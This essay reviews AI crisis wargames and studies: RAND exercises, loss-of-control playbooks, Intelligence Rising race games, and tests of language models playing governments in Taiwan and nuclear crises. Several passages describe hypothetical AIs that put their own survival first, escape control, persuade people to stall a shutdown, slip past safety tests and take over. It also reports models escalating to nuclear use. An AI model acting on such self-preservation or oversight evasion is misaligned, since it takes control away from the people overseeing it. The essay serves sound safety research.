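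Acting with other countries was even slower. In the FlowGPT exercises, officials needed international cooperation to deal with models that cross borders, but negotiations were too slow during the crisis. RAND also found that the United States and its allies lack mechanisms for jointly attributing and responding to hybrid campaigns. A government that can't wait for its allies has to choose a response alone, so allies who would have agreed on a joint response may end up responding differently.

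Thresholds and authority also depend on each other. Officials can use a threshold to identify an emergency, but it gives them no power to respond. In RAND's games on economic disruption and on business and civil society, many of the players, who came from the United States, Europe and Asia, worried that AI would displace workers faster than unemployment systems or retraining could respond. The resulting report recommends emergency fiscal tools that lawmakers authorise in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set level. Without that authorisation, a government could recognise a crisis immediately but still wait months for legislation.

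### Relying on the developer's word

The cabinets in the FlowGPT exercises could not be confident about how dangerous the model was because they had no trustworthy way to assess its risks themselves. They had to rely on the developer's voluntary assessments and whatever other information it chose to share, even though it had an obvious interest in keeping the product available. One minister might accept the company's assurances and another might assume the worst, and neither would have had independent evidence to show the other.

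Developers may want to overstate or understate what their models can do. The American company in Two Moonshots wants government support, so it gains by making its model sound powerful. Ministers therefore can't apply the same correction to every company's claims. They would have to work out what each company wants, and groups can differ on that too.

RAND's report on the economic games recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on AI companies. It also calls for playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) similarly recommends expanding the pool of AI expertise available to government.

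The European exercises were fairly realistic in this respect. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority to oversee advanced models but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test sensitive ones. Britain has built one, with secure testing processes and a close relationship with the United States. A British cabinet could therefore ask its own testers about a model, while a French or German cabinet in the same crisis might have to ask the developer.

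### Loss of control without a plan

Governments have even less to draw on if people can no longer control an AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about how to respond once it happens.

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure followed, along with the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

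RAND's players usually sit on one committee, but participants in this exercise represented separate bodies, including the CIA, the State Department and China. They had to coordinate agencies with different priorities and blind spots while arguing over how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. The exercise therefore adds a source of variation that a single-committee game can hide, because agencies may each improvise and the national response then depends partly on whose improvisation prevails.

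One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* later took a narrower approach, applying the intelligence practice of "indications and warning", or monitoring for signs of a developing threat. Warnings could give officials more time, but someone would still have to decide when the signs justified shutting down a lab.

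RAND ran the 26 games in its synthesis on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026. The scenarios were Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, Remote Control, and two about energy, one European and one Korean. RAND asked players for both immediate and longer-term responses. It describes the setting as a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", so players have much more to decide than how to shut down an AI system.

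Players wanted plans in a variety of scenarios, which suggests that the demand does not come from one extravagant plot. Players in Robot Insurgency, who faced a worldwide machine uprising, wanted a detailed response plan. RAND also collected lists of missing playbooks from games about energy and civil society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, which covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, also lists missing playbooks.

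In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered several possible versions of the world in 2030 instead of working through a single emergency.

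Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress with two levels of human control and three possibilities for how many developers were leading the field, then chose five of the 30 combinations as scenarios. These call for very different responses. If progress stalls, governments might mainly promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, begins to escape control, they might have to destroy the data centre where it is running or shut down much of the internet.

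Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments coordinate emergency plans internationally for that last case. They worry that an escaping system might avoid detection and then use persuasion to weaken people's resolve, gaining time until nobody could stop it. In the FlowGPT exercises, a long debate about whether the situation was a crisis delayed the response. A similar delay could give an escaping system the time it needs to become unstoppable.

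Their discussion of thresholds also helps explain why technical experts can't set a crisis threshold alone. Under their proposal for deciding whether developers may build an advanced system, scientists would estimate its risks and benefits, and a political process would decide how much risk society will accept. A crisis threshold needs both kinds of judgement too. Two governments could accept the same estimate of the danger from an escaped system and still disagree about whether it justified shutting down the internet.

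*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by severity, based on the economic threshold that American agencies already use to identify national-level events. A "deviation" causes damage below that threshold. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Using an existing threshold avoids an argument over where to set one, but officials may not know how much damage an incident will do until the damage has occurred.

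Gruetzemacher also uses three classes of severity, but divides manageable incidents into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit breakers, and adversarial ones, which call for gradually stronger measures. This division would be easier to apply early on, but only if officials could tell an accident from an attack, which the players in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency could not do.

### The case for improvising

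Improvisation may be a sensible response to a threat nobody has seen before. Huang's doubt about a comprehensive plan supports this view, and so do the 30 combinations in the Canadian workshop, since a government could hardly write a detailed plan for each. In the FlowGPT scenario, for example, a plan that relied on pressuring the developer might have worked in turn 1, but would have been little use against a model that criminals could download.

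A crisis can also make better decisions possible. Officials in the European exercises saw that the emergency brought attention, money and political will, which they could use for lasting improvements. A government that had committed to detailed measures years earlier might have made smaller improvements.

A government can also act before it agrees on a threshold. Tentative results in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggest that some capabilities may be worth having regardless of how likely a government thinks a crisis is or how much risk it will accept. If so, ministers who had not agreed on a threshold could still have capabilities to draw on when improvising a response.

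The evidence on the other side is mostly about time. Officials in Europe debated definitions when they wanted to be responding, and players in Societal Warfare could not reach decisions soon enough. These observations from players and organisers are fairly persuasive because serving officials in three countries and a mixed group of Americans made the same complaint. But nobody ran the same crisis with a second set of players who had a good plan, so we can't tell from the exercises how much time a plan would have saved. We also can't tell whether it would have led to better decisions, since some of the debate may have been useful thinking.

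RAND's notetakers also listen for missing playbooks, so almost any game will produce a list of them. A long list is therefore weak evidence that missing playbooks caused groups to choose differently. Even governments that have plans sometimes set them aside in real emergencies.

However, even with many of the things they asked for, players would still have had to improvise. They wanted a trigger for declaring an emergency, a review of weak points in infrastructure, and people in government who could test a model. None of these requires foreseeing the particular crisis. In the FlowGPT exercises, instructions to cut off the model would have been out of date by turn 2, but independent testers would have been useful in both turns. The cabinet would still have had to invent a response to the open-weight competitor, and a different cabinet with the same testers might have responded differently.

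## How moves by rival teams produce outcomes no one planned

RAND scripts the news in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In exercises with rival teams, much of the news in each turn is what the other teams have just done. A team can be right about the threat and have a good plan and the authority it needs, yet still end up with an outcome that no team wanted.

### How a turn of Intelligence Rising works

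Most of the evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and what happened in 43 games. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, lists four teams: the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese company Tencent. A game has four to six turns of about 30 minutes each. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, so each turn covers about two years.

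Every team has some hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and money. Each turn, it chooses two policy actions that the players invent, such as drafting a law, hiring a rival's researchers or launching a cyberattack. It must make at least one action public but can hide the other. It also assigns its AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret.

Teams do research to move up a "technology tree", which shows which advances make others possible. New products bring money and power but also create "concerns", such as automated propaganda, that can damage global stability unless someone deals with them. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

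Teams can negotiate before they decide, but they commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, rolling several six-sided dice for each action and counting a 5 or 6 as a success. Players hear the public results as a story and the results of their own secret moves in private.

A team wins by developing transformative AI safely, or by keeping a three-point lead in any one kind of power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without adequate safety measures.

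### One turn, played through

Here is an invented turn in the middle of a game, with Alphabet slightly ahead in research.

| Team | Public action | Hidden action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Propose a treaty halting advanced AI research | Protect government networks | Safety |
| China | Welcome the treaty | Hack Alphabet to see whether it complies | Safety |
| Alphabet | Endorse the treaty | Recruit researchers abroad | The next level of AI, in secret |
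| Tencent | Offer to share safety research | Lend China its hackers | Safety |

Each team has a reason for what it does. Alphabet worries that some company outside the treaty will carry on anyway. China wants to check a promise before relying on it, and the Americans have no particular reason to doubt a company that has just endorsed their proposal.

Suppose China rolls three dice for the hack and needs at least one success. Each die fails two times in three, so all three fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The hack therefore works about 70% of the time. If it works, China discovers Alphabet's project and copies it. The treaty now looks like an American trick, and two rivals are level near the top of the technology tree. If the hack fails, the treaty goes ahead and Alphabet extends its lead while everyone else has stopped.

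No team chose either result. The American players could not have known which one to prepare for, because they knew about neither the secret research nor the hack. If the teams had made their moves openly, the Americans could have confronted Alphabet before the treaty was at stake. Removing the dice would have settled in advance whether the hack worked, but the Americans would still have been surprised.

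The number of possible turns also grows very quickly. If each of the four teams chooses among just ten plausible pairs of actions, its own decision is manageable, but together the teams can produce 10,000 combinations before anyone assigns a researcher or rolls a die.

### How one treaty collapsed

Players in one online game later described a collapse of this kind. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. China's player signed it while secretly building up cyber power. When China came close to winning through its cyber lead, the Americans privately agreed to ignore a breach of the treaty so that Alphabet could develop cyber weapons.

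Alphabet's player pursued human-level AI, reasoning that if somebody was going to build it, it should be the company that had done the most safety research. The project was public, and it surprised even the facilitator. The American players had already used both their actions for the turn, and in the roughly two minutes they had to respond, they could not think of anything to do. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese-led coalition ended up dominating the world.

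Some of this had very small causes. Alphabet's player had wanted to hide the research but did not understand how secret moves worked. Earlier, China's player had omitted a promise not to hack from a redrafted treaty, and an American player had signed the new version in a hurry without noticing the omission. An observer might have predicted strain on the treaty, but probably not that a player's confusion about the rules would bring it down.

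### What recurred and what varied

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Three facilitators, who had all helped design the game, separately listed the patterns they remembered, then sorted them together. They had completed forms for only 17 games, so most of the frequencies they give are rough.

| How often | What players did |
|---|---|
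| Almost every game | At least one team championed AI safety |
| Most games | Teams deceived one another; governments raced through companies they backed |
| A large minority | Governments competed directly to build advanced AI |
| About a third of the most recent games | China moved against Taiwan mainly because of chips |
| "Quite a few" games | The runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI |
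| A few games | Governments agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly; somebody used nuclear weapons |
| No game | A team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns |

Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Late in a game, one bloc (a government and its country's companies) often led in research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could steal the other's research in the final turn, erasing a lead that players had held for hours. Allies sometimes pooled their cyber power to defend themselves, but a lucky dice roll could still let the theft succeed.

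Responses to a theft were much less consistent. Some teams launched attacks and others opened negotiations. In some games nobody reacted, and both blocs finished their systems. Someone who had watched several games could reasonably have predicted a late theft, but would have had more trouble predicting whether it would lead to a war or a treaty.

The runner-up attacked for a fairly consistent reason. If a rival is about to deploy transformative AI and no treaty protects the losers' independence, the losers may think their state's survival is at stake. A team could therefore be attacked because its research had gone well, even if it had threatened no one. Facilitating the game made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

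In the recent games involving Taiwan, Chinese forces invaded to seize the factories of TSMC, the world's leading manufacturer of advanced chips. This set American and other Western companies back considerably, and China sometimes gained computing power if it could restart production. Losing the factories slowed AI progress but did not stop it. The facilitators regard Taiwan as important but not usually decisive.

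Government teams were often slow and tended to respond to harms from the previous generation of AI. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing transformative AI. In some games, a government acted strongly on safety early and then moved on to other priorities. Stability typically fell as problems accumulated, in one example from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by turn four.

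American elections make the game's outcomes more varied. A die roll decides each election after the facilitator adjusts the odds for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the AI race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. In the game, a new president can abandon an agreement that teams negotiated for hours over several turns.

Even without an election, most agreements to slow down AI or develop it jointly had at least one defection. In some games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply and told it how easily it could cheat under the verification measures in place. A treaty can fail even when a forecaster is right that each government will probably comply. If four parties decide independently and each has an 84% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

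### Why nobody waited

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a lot about AI safety and had spent the game telling others how important it was.

One explanation is that waiting hurts a team when a rival is close behind. For example, a team's system might have an 80% chance of being safe. Another turn of work would raise that to 95%, but a rival has an even chance of deploying first, with a system that has an 80% chance of being safe. The team values its own safe system at +100, the rival's safe system at +20 and a catastrophe at −100, and the race ends when either team deploys.

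- Deploy now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60
- Wait, with no rival: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90
- Wait, with the rival: half of 90, plus half of (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100), which comes to 43

Adding the rival changes the team's best choice from waiting to deploying now, even though the team takes safety just as seriously in both cases. Suppose a treaty guarantees the loser's independence, so that the team values a rival's safe system at +80. Waiting is then worth 67, and the team should wait despite the rival.

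The facilitators came to a similar conclusion from watching. They saw an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states as critical to a good outcome, but were unsure how to enforce one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses the race mathematically and suggests that shared dangers could also change the incentives. When Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) to the model, conditions for cooperation can emerge.

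In the online game with the broken treaty, the Chinese-led coalition spent years validating its safety procedures before it fully deployed its system, but by then it had no serious rival left. Teams in other games sometimes paused development before reaching AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators thought such pauses might be less realistic.

Several teams could also reach transformative AI on the last turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and a single unsafe one was enough to cause a catastrophe. If three systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, all three are safe only 51% of the time. Each team has accepted a 20% risk of catastrophe, but together they have created a 49% risk, which perhaps none of them would have accepted.

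### When the cautious country changes

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also runs exercises in which the players' moves affect one another. AI researcher Steven Adler took part in one with about a dozen people. The roles included the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

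Adler played the AI. A dice roll set the AI's values before play began, and it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests, though it was not evil. The players could not change the roll, and with a different one, the same human decisions might have been much safer.

Two other exercises were compared by someone who took part in both. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI, and more capable, than players expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and people kept control fairly easily. In the second, China was the worried and capable government, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China could not secure a pause, and the AIs won easily.

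The participant attributed this to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States could probably win the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, the American government and its leading AI company were ahead and did not mind the risk, so China had little to offer them. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, refused to support the proposal because they feared opposing the United States.

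To predict a pause, an observer has to know both whether a government wants one and what the other governments could gain without one. Robot Insurgency could not show the second because, although its players could recommend calling Beijing, nobody played the Chinese leaders who might refuse.

One of the organisers replied that China could have played more boldly by pushing harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the scenario again. But the organiser agreed that China's position was difficult, partly because the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. A bolder team might have done better, and an earlier start might have given even a cautious team time to narrow the American lead in computing power. The AI's values may also have differed between the two exercises. The comparison makes the argument about bargaining power more plausible, but each version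 was run only once, which is too few to tell how much bargaining power mattered.

In the second exercise, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which also made new chips from Taiwan more valuable. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories added three a month, a month's production would equal 3% of the total. After strikes that destroyed 80 units, it would equal 15% of the remaining 20. A country that ordered such strikes to slow AI down could therefore give everyone a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

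Meanwhile, the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Eventually, every important player in the exercise had to rely on AI advisers, so rivals who thought they were only competing with one another were also giving the AIs more influence.

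### How much comes from the rules?

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to realise that AI advances might come sooner than expected, and the shorter timeline also kept international politics familiar throughout the game. To the designers' surprise, the faster pace proved more accurate than their estimates. The speed of AI progress in the game is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the races that occur in it.

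The governments' slowness comes more from the rules. The designers limited teams to two policy actions a turn to make attention scarce, so a government gets two actions in roughly two years. A real administration can fight an election, negotiate over trade and draft an AI law in the same month. The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments took the initiative. But players chose to spend their few actions on old problems, which no rule required.

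Facilitators' rulings can also create patterns in the results. Chinese teams nationalised companies more easily than American ones, but an American team that tried it had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. In the online game, China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until the facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That link is plausible, but it came from the moderator rather than a rival team.

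Win conditions may encourage sabotage. In *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a designer planning a game for about 50 people considers giving each faction its own way to win, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its goal. Players would then have reason both to hold back the AI and to sabotage one another. The designer thinks a game without win conditions would feel more scientific but be less satisfying to play. An American player in the online game realised that another team's victory was better than everyone losing, but thought that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The player later wished for a version that everyone could win together.

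Some behaviour went beyond what the rules required. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually sat together and planned their moves jointly, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. This may reflect how players imagine China more than how China would act. The rules also allowed theft but did not require it, and nobody used the option to delay.

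Deploying transformative AI normally ends a game of Intelligence Rising, so a team that breaks a treaty in the last turn never has to deal with the teams it cheated. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that also covers the deployment of AGI. RAND uses the game to draw lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games. Players act as national leaders who have to bring the technology into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. Players who expect to deal with one another after deployment have more reason to keep their promises.

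Real governments do not know when their dealings with each other will end, and most expect to need their neighbours' trust again. But a government may see little value in that trust if it believes the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the others. It could then behave much like a team in its final turn.

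## Who plays the government: officials, students and language models

Players face no real consequences for breaking a treaty in the last turn of a game or for starting a nuclear war. They also differ from the leaders they portray in what they know and whom they answer to. Two groups with the same briefing, plans and rivals can respond differently simply because different people are playing. Some researchers have also had governments played by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

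### What people bring with them

Human players bring knowledge of their institutions, professional beliefs they may never state, and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers and cultures. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so for them differences between players are part of the data. These differences are a drawback for an organiser who wants to know how one particular government would respond, because the choice of players can affect the result.

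RAND's Robot Insurgency runs offer a rough test of how much players' backgrounds matter. One group consisted entirely of government people and another almost entirely of analysts, yet all four groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew that AI agents were responsible. On that question, learning who was responsible seems to have mattered more than the players' careers. Experience could have mattered more in the first turn, but RAND did not report each group's preferences for that turn.

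Organisers may also overrate the difference between officials and everyone else. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed experiments run on both political elites and members of the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the gaps in the groups' attitudes come from demographic differences rather than expertise.

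This is encouraging for anyone who can only recruit students, but reacting to one changed fact in an experiment is a narrower task than managing a crisis. A former Treasury official may be no more likely than a student to favor sanctions but still know which ones the department could impose within days. That knowledge is probably most useful in open discussions like RAND's, where players can propose actions the scenario's designers didn't anticipate, and it is less useful in a game that gives everyone the same short list of options.

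Officials and students both know that nobody will die because of what they decide, and that the organisers expect a decision within a few hours. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay for the national security outlet War on the Rocks, say that games give players a strong bias toward action, contrary to reality. A real cabinet can adjourn until the morning, while a team that spends its only two hours waiting for better intelligence may feel that it has wasted the session. But players' decisions have consequences inside the game, and Panda and Reddie think this arguably makes a game more realistic than a survey.

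### Playing someone else's president

Players also have to imagine how another person would decide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players of Intelligence Rising struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Because the game includes regular elections, the same player may have to abandon a policy that took an hour to develop. Players can make American policy look steadier than it would be by keeping the old policy, or more erratic by exaggerating the new president's differences.

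The facilitators concluded that a transfer of power to the right can set back American AI policy, and that China was generally more consistent and rational in its efforts to reduce risk. Both conclusions rest on how players portrayed the two countries, though they may still be sound. Under the rules, only the American team faces elections, which would make China look steadier whoever played it.

In games that Western institutions run, the people playing China's leaders are often Westerners making educated guesses. They may know what the Chinese government has said about AI, but few will know how its leaders argue in private or what they fear from one another. If most players picture China as patient and calculating, the teams playing China will behave alike from game to game, and an observer could mistake a shared stereotype for a reliable prediction.

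Over the four years of games, players became better informed about AI risk and more confident in portraying their roles. A change in how teams behaved between 2020 and 2024 could therefore reflect the players' greater knowledge rather than any change in the world. The more confident players also didn't necessarily portray their roles more accurately.

### The people who run the game

The three lead facilitators of the game Intelligence Rising helped design it, ran it and wrote the main account of what players did. One of the game's two stated purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The facilitators therefore have a message to convey, and they also set the odds and describe the consequences of each move.

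As a precaution, someone outside the group led the three facilitators in recalling and comparing what they had seen. This makes it harder for one person's memory to dominate, but it offers less protection against assumptions that all three share.

Running the game also made them more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the AI race, provided that an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. A facilitator whose views shift in this way might give a treaty slightly better odds in later games, or mention it to players sooner. Nobody has shown that this happened. Organisers could check by having outsiders run some of the games, or by asking two facilitators to set the odds for the same move independently.

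### Experts and language models near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford University wargame in which teams of experts and, separately, language models advised the US President on the same crisis. The game is set in 2026, with an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese maritime militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to the ships, and the militia has fired light weapons at an American helicopter. The players act as deputies to the President's senior advisers. They have a new AI-enabled defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

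In the first of two turns, or "moves", the teams recommended when the ships should open fire and how far to trust the new weapon. The President had given them three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers randomly varied how often the weapon had assessed threats correctly in tests (70–85% or 95–99% of the time) and how much training its crews had (basic or extensive).

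The second turn began the same way for every team, whatever it had advised. The President had let the weapon fire by itself, and it had killed members of the Chinese militia. Depending on the team, China then either condemned the Americans but pulled its boats back, or claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Because the researchers scripted these responses, no player had to guess how China's leaders would act, and no team could deter or provoke them.

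In the 2024 conference version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues reported 107 experts in 21 teams, with backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the military and government. The latest version has 214 experts in 48 teams. The study varied two facts about the weapon, each with two possible values, and used two versions of China, which makes eight combinations. An even split would put six teams in each combination in the latest version, compared with fewer than three in the earlier one.

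The expert teams' responses varied. Lamparth and colleagues classified each action as aggressive or de-escalatory, then calculated how likely players were to be aggressive in the second turn, given what they had done in the first.

| Players | Aggressive in turn 2 after an aggressive turn 1 | Aggressive in turn 2 after a de-escalatory turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
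| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

If all the expert teams had shared the same inclinations, the two figures in the first row would be about equal. The gap suggests that some teams were consistently more cautious than others, so seeing a team's first decision would help an observer predict its second. The estimate is rough, since the 65% could plausibly be anything from 50% to 78%. Some of the variety in the second turn also arose because the researchers gave teams different versions of China.

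In the second turn, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. "Aggressive" actions included gathering foreign intelligence and trying to preserve the status quo, as well as invasion, so the high percentages do not mean that nearly every team wanted a war. The differences between the rows are more informative, and they suggest that the models varied less than the experts did.

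### What the models got wrong

In the games played by language models, one model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out their conversation, and then gave the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the smaller sample of experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight.

The remaining actions included some of the most dangerous. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself, while GPT-4 was more likely to let it choose targets but leave the firing to a person. GPT-3.5 also recommended firing on nearby Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. An organiser who swapped one model for the other would therefore have changed the American response to the same crisis.

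When the researchers included the President's priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend holding fire. Both models may have given the most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives, which is a defensible but risky reading of the orders.

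The conversations also differed from those of real teams. Simulated players gave short statements and hardly ever disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they were instructed to argue. The conversations still affected decisions, which were more aggressive when a model was asked to write a conversation than when it was asked for the decisions directly.

For anyone studying the choice of players, the models' most serious failure was in simulating personality. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but neither description made a statistically significant difference to what any of the models chose. These models therefore could not have shown how a hawkish cabinet would act differently from a dovish one.

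All three models are now several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce less stilted conversations, and had already seen some improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They were more doubtful that further training would remove the models' unpredictable strategic preferences.

### How much agreement is enough?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students at American universities. The students had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a menu of three to six options. The models received the same reading and menus.

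In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about the level expected by chance. Random choice among three options would match the students 33% of the time, and among six options 17% of the time.

The models did match the students on one broad pattern, with both choosing more severe actions in the second round. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation and lowest in the Arctic one, so models may be better stand-ins when everyone is working on the same problem than when countries are competing.

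We can't tell whether the models are poor substitutes for students, because we don't know how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. The first round contains 63 decisions across 22 roles, or about three per role, which is what a single group would produce. A match of 33% would be very poor if student groups normally agreed 90% of the time, but quite good if they agreed 35% of the time.

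Counting matches can also reward the wrong model. Suppose 60 of 100 expert teams would call Beijing in a crisis and 40 would mobilise. Two teams picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), and a model that reproduced the split exactly would also score 52%. A model that always calls Beijing would score 60%, higher than another expert team would, although it never predicts mobilisation.

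The second model is much more useful to a government that wants to know the range of possible responses. Researchers could discover this only by comparing the whole distribution of choices, which requires many human teams playing the same role.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Language models have also played both sides of a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

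In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Threats of strategic nuclear strikes occurred in 76% of them.

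| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of random accidents built into the game. These accidents replaced a model's chosen action with one higher up the escalation ladder, and only that model was told what had happened. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once.

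The ladder also included eight concessions, from minimal ones to surrender, but no model chose one. The most accommodating action they took was returning to the starting line, which made up about 7% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it always used them and won 75% of the time. Opponents that had come to predict restraint were badly wrong. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. Even so, predictions based only on the open-ended games would have been poor guides to the games with deadlines.

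The models portrayed their assigned leaders with some success. One country's leader was supposed to be cautious and the other unpredictable, and Gemini's responses described using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But each model kept the same general style whichever country it led. Payne takes this as a sign that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. It is a problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a particular leader, because the choice of model may matter more than the description of the leader.

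### Were the models escalating, or was the game?

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautioned that Payne's scenarios were extreme, often involving first strikes or annihilation, and that Payne had not used the companies' top-tier models. Payne also noted that newer versions might behave differently.

Panda and Reddie object more fundamentally that games between language models provide data about language models, while wargames exist to study people. On this view, running more games would teach us more about the models but not how a human president would behave. The escalation did not surprise them, because the strategic writing available for training is full of threats and deterrence and contains much less about how to back down.

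League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war, but they doubt the explanation for the escalation. They ran their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

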